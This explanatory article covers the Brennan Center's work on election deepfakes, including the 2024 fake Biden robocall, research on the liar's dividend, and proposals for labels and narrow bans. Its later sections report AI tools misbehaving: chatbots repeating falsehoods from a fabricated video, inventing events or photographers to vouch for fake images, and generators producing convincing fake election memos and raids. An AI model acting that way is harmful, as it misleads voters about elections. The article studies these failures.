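# The Brennan Center for Justice on political deepfakes, the liar's dividend and state election laws

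## The Center and the fake Biden robocall of January 2024

The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law, named after the US Supreme Court justice William J. Brennan Jr. It is best known for its work on voting rights and campaign finance. Since 2023 it has also worked on deceptive AI-generated content in American election campaigns. Michael Waldman, its president, covers the subject in a weekly newsletter. Lawrence Norden and Daniel Weiner, who lead its work on elections and government, write longer analyses, as does Mekela Panditharatne, a senior counsel in its democracy program. The Center also campaigns for legislation, so its briefs combine research and advocacy.

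Much of this writing concerns deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In *The Danger of Deepfakes to Democracy*, Waldman (2024) worried most about audio, which he thought was easier to manipulate than pictures and harder to recognise as fake.

American lawmakers have mostly tried to regulate campaign deepfakes through disclosure rules, which allow manipulated content if it is labeled as manipulated, or prohibitions, which ban certain manipulated content even if it is labeled. The Center has proposed both kinds, and many states have since passed laws. All of these measures raise First Amendment problems because US courts apply strict scrutiny to most limits on the content of political speech. To pass this difficult test, a limit must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

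The Center's clearest early case was a phone call.

### The call

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters got a call from what sounded like President Joe Biden. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early slot at Biden's request, and he had kept his name off the ballot, so his supporters were asking people to write it in. The voice used a favourite Biden phrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", accused Republicans of trying to draw Democrats and independents into the Republican primary, and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in the primary does not stop anyone voting in November, as Swenson and Weissert (2024) pointed out in *‘What a bunch of malarkey’* for the Associated Press (AP).

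The fullest account of that weekend is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. The FCC drew on emails, subpoenas and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible. On Friday, Kramer asked a firm called Voice Broadcasting to make roughly 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, whom The Washington Post named as Paul Carpenter, a magician. Carpenter used voice-cloning software from the company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

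Kramer still needed a caller ID number. He searched the public filings of the political committee behind the write-in campaign and found its treasurer, the former state Democratic chair Kathy Sullivan. He told Voice Broadcasting to display her cellphone number, a practice known as spoofing. He later explained that people are more likely to answer calls from a local number. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, the firm had placed 9,581 calls to a list of likely Democratic voters, and puzzled strangers had been calling Sullivan for almost an hour.

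Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation, and a carrier called Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the calls onto the public network. Phone companies are supposed to catch such calls. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the originating carrier signs each call with a grade. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) accused Lingo of sending 2,000 of the spoofed calls with an A, which made the receiving phone companies less likely to block them or flag them as suspicious.

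People remembered the price. The Center said the audio cost $1 and took under 20 minutes to make, while Kramer told the Post that the job took less than half an hour. Those figures cover only the production of the audio. Kramer paid Carpenter $150, and the dialling cost extra. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the recording for the AP and judged it a relatively low-quality fake.

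### The legal aftermath

Investigators traced the call to the companies in about two weeks, although Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call. On 6 February, New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, named Life Corporation as the source and ordered it to stop under an existing voter suppression law, according to the state Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Kramer's role stayed hidden until Carpenter went to NBC News on 23 February. Three days later, Kramer took responsibility and said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI could be.

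The FCC ruled on 8 February that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice. In its press release, the FCC (2024) overstated the ruling's effect by announcing that it made AI voices in robocalls illegal. The law firm Wiley noted the next day in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remained legal, subject to the same restrictions as calls using any other recorded voice. A campaign could still make them with the recipient's prior consent.

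The FCC did not rely on the ruling for its own penalties. Inside Global Tech (2024) observed that neither Kramer nor Lingo was accused of violating the 1991 act. The FCC pursued Lingo over its false A grades, proposed a $2 million penalty, and settled in August 2024 for $1 million and stricter checks on customers. That September it fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids displaying false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. It set the fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled it because the conduct was deliberate and egregious. A human impressionist reading the same script from the same spoofed number would have broken the same law. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of intent and a reason for a heavier penalty.

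Kramer did not contest the fine and has said that he will not pay it. He may never have to, because the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that FCC fines are not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which considers the facts afresh. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the department has five years from the date of an order to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in Kramer's case. The department does sometimes sue, and has won a judgment of nearly $10 million against another spoofer, Scott Rhodes.

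The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, a pair for each of the 13 identified recipients. Eleven counts of each charge went to trial in Belknap County, and the jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 on 13 June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted organising the call and testified that he meant it as a warning.

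Kramer's lawyers made arguments that had little to do with AI, which Ramer (2025) describes in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. They said the suppression law did not apply because the national party had refused to sanction the primary, making it only a straw poll. They also said Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Ramer writes that the jurors "apparently agreed", but this is hard to confirm because they gave no reasons.

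The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, did better in federal court. In March 2024 the League and three voters who had received the call sued under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the 1991 robocall law and New Hampshire's rules on political phone messages. The federal government backed their right to sue, according to ABC News' *Justice Department defends group's right to sue over AI robocalls*. The three companies settled in 2025. Two of them, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting, conceded in a consent judgment quoted by the League that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

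Kramer never answered the suit, and in November 2025 the judge entered a default judgment against him on all four claims. The order bars him from running such a scheme again and awards each voter $7,500. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) calculates this as $500 under the federal robocall law plus $2,000 under the state laws, tripled because he acted knowingly. His acquittal did not prevent the judgment because the civil claims rested on different statutes and a lower standard of proof. Kramer told the AP, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that he had not responded because a jury had already cleared him, and that he would not pay this either. But the court had entered his default in August 2024, ten months before the verdict, which contradicts his explanation.

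### The Center's reading

The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* appeared in April 2024, before any of these penalties or verdicts. It describes the robocall as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter American voters, but much of the paper is about the long history of voter deception. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls told people that voting would take place a day later. In 2018 and 2020, false reports of immigration officers at polling places circulated among Latino voters. Within days of the New Hampshire call, Panditharatne had argued that robocalls have long carried lies about how and when to vote, and that voice cloning may make the method more attractive, according to NBC News Clone's *Fake Biden robocall telling Democrats not to vote*, a rewritten copy of the network's story.

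The Center argues that AI makes such deception cheaper and faster, and lets the deceiver imitate a voice that people trust. Its brief does not predict that AI will overcome partisanship or good information, but argues that a small effect, repeated across millions of voters, could matter. The Center applies similar reasoning to mass challenges against voters' registrations. In Georgia, a handful of activists had challenged close to 100,000 registrations using crude data matching, and a tool called EagleAI was now advertised as able to prepare the forms in a few clicks.

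The brief describes several gaps in the law at the time. Political robocalls to landlines needed no consent, even if they used a cloned voice, and landline users are disproportionately over 65. Robocalls to cellphones did need consent, but voters could give it without realising. Prosecutors struggled to prove intent, and some misleading messages were ambiguous enough to fall outside the law.

The Center's main remedy is a stronger law against deceptive practices, which means knowingly spreading falsehoods about when, where or how to vote in order to stop people voting. Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia had versions of such a law. A federal bill, the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, would cover the 60 days before a federal election. The Center wanted to extend these laws to people who build AI tools to spread such falsehoods. Several of the existing texts require a defendant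 to know that the particular claim was false, but the maker of a deceptive chatbot may never see its individual claims. Under the Center's proposal, it would be enough for the maker to know that the tool was designed to produce false claims.

The Center also asked for limits on fabricated scenes of broken voting machines or polling-place emergencies meant to keep voters away. The limits would apply to fakes made with Photoshop as well as AI, and the Center expected courts to give such material less protection than fakes about a candidate. It wanted lawmakers to close the landline exemption for robocalls and to require clear notice of AI use before a voter's consent counts. Phone carriers and handset makers would have to screen calls for cloned voices.

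### Did existing law fall short?

The robocall exposed less of a gap in the law on AI than the brief suggests. New Hampshire's voter suppression statute covers attempts to deter voters by "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information", which is about as broad as such a law can get. The federal court found Kramer liable under four laws that he could have broken with an ordinary recording. The trial that the state lost was about an unsanctioned primary and an undeclared candidate. A deepfake statute would not obviously have changed that outcome unless it also covered write-in campaigns.

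The enforcement record looks poor. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer, who planned the robocall, owed $6 million to the government and $22,500 to three voters, and as of December 2025 was refusing to pay any of it. The League's win is also a weaker precedent than it looks because it came by default, which means the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The court also assumed, without deciding, that private parties may sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree.

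The Center's point about intent holds up better. Kramer's claim that the robocall was a public-spirited stunt may have helped him with the jury, though the FCC readily found intent on the written record when he did not reply. The brief itself contains a stronger example. It cites the 2023 conviction of Douglass Mackey, an influencer who had posted fake Clinton advertisements telling Black voters to vote from home, as a case where existing law worked. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out that conviction in July 2025 for lack of proof that he had knowingly joined a conspiracy.

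Some of the proposed remedies fit the New Hampshire case better than others. Developer liability would not have applied to ElevenLabs, which sold a general-purpose voice tool, or to Carpenter, who by Kramer's account did not know what the recording was for. The federal bill might have covered Kramer, but the script only implied a false rule and never stated one or gave a wrong date. The FCC read "save your vote" as a false statement of fact, but a defence lawyer would call it bad political advice. Better notice before consent would have changed nothing, because Kramer was hiding his identity. The landline exemption went largely untested because he never appeared to claim it. Screening by carriers comes closest to addressing what went wrong, although Lingo could have stopped its share of the calls without AI detection by checking who owned the number.

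In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political robocalls, including those with AI voices, reach cellphones without prior consent. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center that approval could spread deepfakes of recognisable voices just before the vote. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). The consent rule still stood in late October, days before the election.

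### Did the calls keep anyone at home?

There is no good evidence that the calls kept people from voting. All three voters in the League's suit realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who spoke to the AP, briefly believed the voice but saw that the message made no sense. These accounts are weak evidence, since people who spot a fake are the ones likely to complain about it. Still, Formella told voters the day before the primary to disregard the message, news coverage was heavy, and Biden won as a write-in.

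The number of calls also limits the effect they could have had. If one call in a hundred had kept a voter at home, the loss would have been about 96 votes. Nobody had to establish a figure, because the fine, the civil claims and the criminal charges all depended on what Kramer attempted. No study seems to have measured turnout among the people he called, though investigators have the call records and researchers could in principle match them against the lists of who voted.

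David Becker, a former Justice Department lawyer who runs the Center for Election Innovation and Research, told the AP at the time that he could not tell whether the caller mainly wanted to suppress votes or to weaken Americans' grasp of what is true. A study of turnout would not measure the second kind of harm.

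## The liar's dividend and the difficulty of telling real from fake

The New Hampshire robocall passed off a fake voice as real, but a politician can also gain by dismissing a real recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in a 2019 article in the California Law Review. They reasoned that once people know how convincing deepfakes can be, they have grounds to doubt any recording, and someone caught on tape can exploit that doubt. They also noted that warning the public about deepfakes may make such lies easier to tell.

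Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice in 2024, Waldman complained that Donald Trump had taken to saying that any video that made him look bad was fake. That August, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a rally crowd. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* cites this claim as an example of the liar's dividend, although Trump had no scandal to escape.

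Two outside researchers, Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn, wrote the Brennan Center's detailed treatment of the liar's dividend, *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*. The Center published it on 23 January 2024, the day New Hampshire voted. Both men worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had organized a series of essays on AI and democracy with the Brennan Center.

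### The liar's calculation

Goldstein and Lohn write that a politician who falsely dismisses a damaging recording as AI-generated may keep support that they would otherwise lose. If the public learns that the recording is real, the politician has to answer for the lie as well as the original offence. According to CSET's summary, the essay also predicts that false claims that real material is AI-generated will become more persuasive as AI-generated material becomes more realistic and more common.

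As a rough model, suppose a successful lie saves a politician G in support, an exposed lie loses them a further C, and the lie succeeds with probability p. Lying benefits the politician on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(G + C). A politician who would lose twice as much from exposure as they would gain from success needs a better than two-in-three chance of succeeding. Better deepfakes raise p for all politicians, including those who have never been the target of one.

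A politician can make the claim in three ways. The first is to deny that the recording is genuine, as the American mayor Jim Fouts did when he called tapes of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes". The second is to raise doubt without saying anything that a journalist could disprove. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, came close to this in 2017 when reporters asked him about images of police violence in Catalonia. He said that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) recount both episodes in *The Liar's Dividend*. The third is to say nothing and leave the accusation to surrogates, whom the campaign can disown if the recording proves genuine. Raising doubt and using surrogates both reduce C, though presumably they also persuade fewer people than a flat denial.

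Goldstein and Lohn propose three remedies and concede that none is a complete answer. Norms against such lies would raise C, because a politician caught lying would face worse consequences. Technology for checking where a recording came from would lower p. Public education would also lower p if it made people better at judging what they see. But Chesney and Citron's warning applies here, since a campaign that mainly teaches people that anything could be fake would raise p.

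A Sudanese case shows how calling a real recording fake can go wrong for a politician. After a recording of the politician Ardol became public, he posted on Twitter that AI had produced it. He argued that his opponents could have made the fake because samples of his voice were publicly available and the technology had advanced. Investigators established that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares the public's response with the response to a tweet containing an actual deepfake.

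Ardol chose outright denial, which gave investigators a definite claim to disprove. His explanation included a plausible mechanism and a culprit, but most people rejected it. They pointed to the inside jokes and local jargon in the recording, which they thought AI could not produce. People trusted his tweet less than the one with the real deepfake, but they were also more uncertain about it, so he may have benefited from the confusion. The study does not measure whether he lost or kept supporters.

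The public was right about this recording, but the same reasoning may not work for much longer. AI systems now write and speak far more fluently, and a person who knew the jokes could always have put them in a script for a cloned voice to read. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers behind the main experiments on the liar's dividend, notes that experts have sometimes failed to settle whether a recording was fake and that detection software has proved unreliable. In such cases, a politician who falsely calls a real recording fake runs little risk of exposure.

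### Does the lie work?

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, while 3,467 people in two of the studies watched a video.

In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement dismissing the story or video as fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined these ratings into an index and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on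 how widely people's answers vary. In political psychology, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

Two of the studies, carried out 21 months apart with the same design, allow a direct comparison of text and video:

| How participants learned of the scandal | Gain from raising doubt | Gain from blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
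| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant gain | 0.14 |

False denials of a written report worked well. In the first study, about 44 percent of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician.

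Video was much harder to explain away, except in a later study run just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been running high. People had also become more familiar with deepfakes by then. The share who had never heard of them fell from 22 percent in the first study to 8 percent in the later one. The researchers could not tell which of these differences mattered, or whether the later study had simply recruited different people.

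The results for text are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear, because participants who read a text report saw the politician call the story false and misleading, which politicians were doing long before deepfakes. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation beat apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead of 0.06 over a plain denial was not statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's liars may do no better than their predecessors. They also suggest that the spread of misinformation may have made plain denials more effective too, which their experiment could not test.

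It is also unclear how the lie works. In the last study, the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of the people who had seen no response, 44 percent believed the politician had, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who had seen a false denial. Earlier studies used a vaguer question and found no significant change in belief. Some people may believe the scandal and still reward a politician for fighting back.

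The experiments have two gaps that matter for the Center's argument. They dealt with offensive remarks by people who had left politics, so they don't show how voters would treat a current candidate accused of something worse. They also never tested audio on its own, the medium that most worried Waldman and the one Ardol had to explain away.

### Newer evidence on video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, reached a more worrying result. In early 2024 they showed people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale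 and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

The effect is large, but much of it may come from comparing the lie with an apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the accusation, which is bound to hurt ratings of competence and reliability. The belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the gap. The experiment had no group that saw the politician stay silent, so it cannot show whether lying works better than saying nothing. The American experiments did test this for video.

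The sample was also small and unusual: 182 people, mostly students, who could not vote in either politician's district and had little reason to know the clips. Grohmann and colleagues see the unfamiliarity as an advantage, because participants in the American experiments had found half of the videos somewhat familiar and may have trusted them more as a result. They have a point, since voters usually haven't seen the clip before when a new scandal breaks. A slurred speech is also easier to doubt than a clearly spoken insult.

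Some voters may dismiss a real video as fake without a politician telling them to. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, asked people to sort authentic videos from deepfakes. Participants often mistook a genuine video for a deepfake when it showed a leading figure from their own party in a scandal. The researchers also found that information about deepfakes and reminders to think about accuracy only sometimes reduced the effects of the fakes, and then only somewhat. This suggests that the public education Goldstein and Lohn recommend may have limited effect.

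The studies partly support the essay's forecast. False denials of video failed in 2021, worked in one form in 2022, and worked better than an apology in 2024. These results move in the forecast direction, but the studies differ too much in their participants, scandals and comparisons to establish a trend. Repeating the American video experiment today, preferably with an audio version, would be a much better test.

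### The Center's tests of AI tools

A voter who doubts a recording may now ask a chatbot about it. Between February and August 2026, the Center tested how well that works and published the results in a brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Lawrence Norden, one of its seven authors, discussed the findings with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Another member of the team described them in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

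The researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and tested six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and other topics. All six rejected every theory, even under repeated questioning. Norden had expected them to do worse, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Norden told Hendrix many of the broken links pointed to government pages the Trump administration had taken down.

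These were mostly old theories that fact-checkers had already answered thoroughly. Norden argued that new rumours tend to repeat old themes, so the chatbots should cope with those too. An episode in October 2026 suggests this was too optimistic. The day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. When a scandal about one candidate is newly fabricated, chatbots have no earlier fact-checks of it to draw on.

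In the Center's other tests, every image, video and audio tool produced convincing false election content, including a fake federal memo about ineligible voters and a picture of a made-up raid on a voter registration drive. The Center then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. Some invented an event that the picture supposedly showed or a photographer who had supposedly taken it.

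In October, weeks before the midterms, the Center repeated the image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. Its ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the earlier tests, but it now consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, and its slower version refused to make a fake government memo. Google's Gemini had put a visible watermark on its images in the spring but no longer did. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

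The claim that models are "more willing than ever" overstates these results. One company improved, and Ahmed identifies two whose tools made convincing fakes easier to create. Google's change was in labelling, since Gemini had already been willing to make the images. The evidence for greater willingness is therefore mainly one fake order from Meta AI.

The tests covered a small set of tools and requests, and companies change their products often enough that results from April may not hold in October. The tests also did not measure whether anyone outside the Center would have believed the fakes or voted differently because of them. They did show that the tools could make such material shortly before an election, and that asking a chatbot was a poor way to check it.

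### What provenance data can and cannot prove

The poor results on detection matter because Goldstein and Lohn hoped provenance data would help. Provenance data is attached to or embedded in a file and records where the file came from and whether AI made or changed it. A chatbot that reads this data does not have to guess from how a picture looks.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires AI companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer the public free detection tools. But Norden explained to Hendrix that the law does not require companies to use a format that other companies' tools can read, so ChatGPT may be unable to read the provenance data in an image from Gemini. Norden wants a common standard, or at least tools that work across companies.

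The Center checked again after the law came into force and found that chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026), Ahmed explains that most did not check for the labels. Gemini was the exception in the tests Norden described in August. It read the provenance data, identified AI images more accurately, and told users when the evidence was inconclusive. Its improvement suggests that provenance data can help chatbots spot fakes if companies make them check for it.

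The California law's labels for AI-generated images would do less about the liar's dividend, because a journalist facing a lying politician needs to show that a recording is real. A missing label cannot prove that, since some tools add no label and files can lose their labels when people copy and repost them. Norden and Ahmed describe chatbots accepting fakes as genuine, but a liar benefits when people reject genuine recordings as fakes. The published results do not show how often chatbots make that mistake.

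Marking genuine material is the more direct approach. In *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, 2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says campaigns should invest heavily in watermarking their authentic releases. This would help a campaign disown a fake press release or advertisement, but it would not help authenticate a secretly recorded conversation, which the campaign has every reason not to vouch for. Proof that the recording is real would have to come from the phone or camera that made it, and the person who leaked it may have removed identifying data to protect themselves.

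Even good proof that a video is real doesn't help unless people believe it. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that provenance systems are only as credible as the institutions that validate them. The partisans who mistook real videos of their own leaders for deepfakes would be hard to convince with any certificate of authenticity.

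Provenance data also helps little when voters learn of a scandal from a written report, the format in which the American experiments found the largest and most consistent dividend. A fact-check may help more. In one of those experiments, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's false claim with a statement rejecting it, and the gain in support disappeared. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations before the fact-check, so the result is encouraging but needs repeating with a more effective false claim.

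## The Center's proposals for labels and narrow bans

The Center's main proposal for dealing with political deepfakes is to require campaigns to label them. Weiner and Norden set out the idea in December 2023 in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena*, a brief for lawmakers. The election-law scholar Rick Hasen (2023) wrote in a blog post that the brief echoed many recommendations in his book *Cheap Speech*. Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest version of the proposal in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, published in February 2025.

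Both documents call for labels on most manipulated media in campaign advertising and bans on a few especially harmful kinds, but the 2025 report proposes narrower bans. In 2023 Weiner and Norden saw a strong case for outlawing at least some deepfakes of a candidate put out by an opponent. They thought broader bans might also survive in court if they applied only shortly before an election, as in Texas (30 days) and Minnesota (90 days). The 2025 report recommends no ban on fakes of candidates as such. A likely reason is that a federal judge had blocked a California deepfake law in October 2024, a ruling the report cites in urging careful drafting.

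The Center extended its labeling proposals to campaign chatbots and social media bots. In a newsletter looking ahead to 2025, Waldman had already called for campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to engage voters.

### Why labels have more room than bans

Campaign advertising is political speech, which US courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind. Weiner and Norden accept that the government cannot ban speech merely because it is deceptive. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. Lawmakers have to identify a harm beyond the deception itself and tailor the law to it.

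The main harm Weiner and Norden identify is to voters' ability to make informed decisions. They quote *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a founding decision on campaign finance, in which the Court called citizens' ability to make "informed choices among candidates for office" essential. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court later let corporations and unions spend without limit on independent election ads but upheld rules that make sponsors identify themselves, because such rules do not "prevent anyone from speaking". Courts judge these rules by exacting scrutiny, a milder test that requires a substantial relation between the rule and an important government interest. A labelled ad can still run, so the Center expects courts to allow labelling laws much more readily than bans.

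The precedents support the Center's proposals less clearly than this suggests. The sentence from *Buckley* comes from a passage on why political speech deserves the broadest protection, so an opponent of regulation could quote it too. The Court's separate reasons for upholding donor disclosure in that case help the Center more. But in 2021 the Court made exacting scrutiny harder to pass, ruling in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* that disclosure rules must be narrowly tailored.

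The analogy with campaign finance is weakest on the content of the required statement. "Paid for by Friends of Jane Smith" is a fact about the sponsor that anyone can check against the campaign's accounts, and it doesn't contradict the ad's message. A label reading "This video has been manipulated" forces the sponsor to contradict its own ad. The Supreme Court has been wary of compelled messages, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it sided with pregnancy centres that objected to notices California made them post.

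Weiner and Norden reply that a deepfake is false by definition, so officials have less room to punish opinions they dislike. This argument works for an entirely invented speech but is weaker for an edited clip, where someone has to decide how misleading the edit is, possibly days before an election.

### What would need a label

Panditharatne and colleagues would require a label only if the content gave a reasonable viewer or listener a "significantly different understanding of the speech or events depicted". They set the threshold high because voters would learn to ignore disclaimers that appeared on nearly every ad, and they accept that some harmful material will go unlabeled.

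The Center's proposals would cover manipulated media however it was made, with the same rule for photo-editing software as for deepfakes. A 2020 video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seem drunk involved no AI. The Center also wants the rules to cover audio. Meta's rules on manipulated media once applied only to video, so they did not cover fake recordings of the party leader Michal Šimečka that spread on Facebook before Slovakia's 2023 election. In one, he seemed to discuss rigging the vote.

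Panditharatne and colleagues propose a short, plain label modeled on New York's law: "This image has been manipulated", with "video" or "audio" substituted as needed. The label's timing also matters. Weiner and Norden describe other fake Slovak recordings that carried an AI disclaimer, but only 15 seconds into a 20-second clip.

Candidates, parties, political action committees (PACs) and others who buy ads to influence voters would have to label deepfakes, as would people whom campaigns pay to post them. The rules would mostly exempt ordinary people posting their own views, since courts are more likely to strike down laws that reach them. That exemption is sensible on constitutional grounds, but it leaves out fakes that unpaid supporters make and post.

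The Center proposes that large online platforms partly fill that gap. They would keep public records of the political ads they sell, noting which ones contain synthetic material, and could also have to detect and label other deceptive election content. Panditharatne and colleagues suggest California's AI Transparency Act as a possible model. Ahmed later found that most chatbots do not look for the digital labels the act requires.

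News coverage would be exempt, so that journalists could show a fake while reporting on it. The Center has become more hesitant about exempting satire. In 2023 Weiner and Norden wanted clear exceptions for parody, but the 2025 report says only that there "could be a case" for exempting some of it. The change is odd, because the California ruling concerned a video that many people considered a parody of Kamala Harris. The Center concedes that an exemption might have been appropriate in that case.

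### The narrow bans

The Center does not think labels are enough in every case. Viewers miss them, people can edit them out, and regulators struggle to police online ads that only small groups of voters see. The Center therefore wants to ban some content even when it is labeled, starting with falsehoods about where, when or how to vote, which deceptive practices laws address.

The Center also wants to ban the fabricated scenes of trouble at the polls that it had warned about after the robocall, and fakes of election workers turning voters away. The ban would apply to people who knowingly distribute such material in the 60 days before an election to stop others from voting. Affected voters and voter-assistance groups could sue. Attorneys general would have to correct the false information if election officials could not do so adequately.

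The Center is less definite about banning faked evidence of fraud, such as a video of officials destroying ballots. In 2023, Weiner and Norden saw a strong case for a ban, citing the false claims of fraud behind the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In its 2025 report, the Center asks lawmakers only to "consider" one.

That caution seems right. The Supreme Court remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A deepfake of a fire at a polling place is not quite covered by that wording but does the same harm. But whether officials ran an honest election is a political question, and a ban on deepfakes of election fraud would let the government prosecute people for accusing its own officials.

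Another problem is that a ban ending on election day would lapse just as faked evidence of fraud became most dangerous. The Capitol attack, for instance, came two months after the 2020 election. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) identify only one state law that applies after an election, the California law that the judge blocked.

### Campaign chatbots

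Panditharatne and colleagues would also make campaigns, parties and PACs label chatbots that talk to voters, as well as bot accounts that pose as people on social media. If a bot account shared AI-written posts, its label would have to disclose both facts. They worried that chatbots would make promises the candidate did not support, or use personal data to tailor falsehoods to each voter.

By 2026 such chatbots were on sale. Deseret News (2026) describes Convos, a company that sends mass texts for campaigns in the hope that recipients will start talking to an AI model trained on material such as the candidate's website. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reported for NPR that companies were teaching bots to sound like the candidate. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win organises and raises funds for progressives, thought the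 risks outweighed the benefits, partly because users can provoke a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things". North Dakota and California already require a disclosure in the first message, according to WNYC's copy of the story.

The Center returned to the subject on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, with an article by an outside contributor, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*. Bayar (2026) warned that voters could receive false information or promises the campaign might not endorse.

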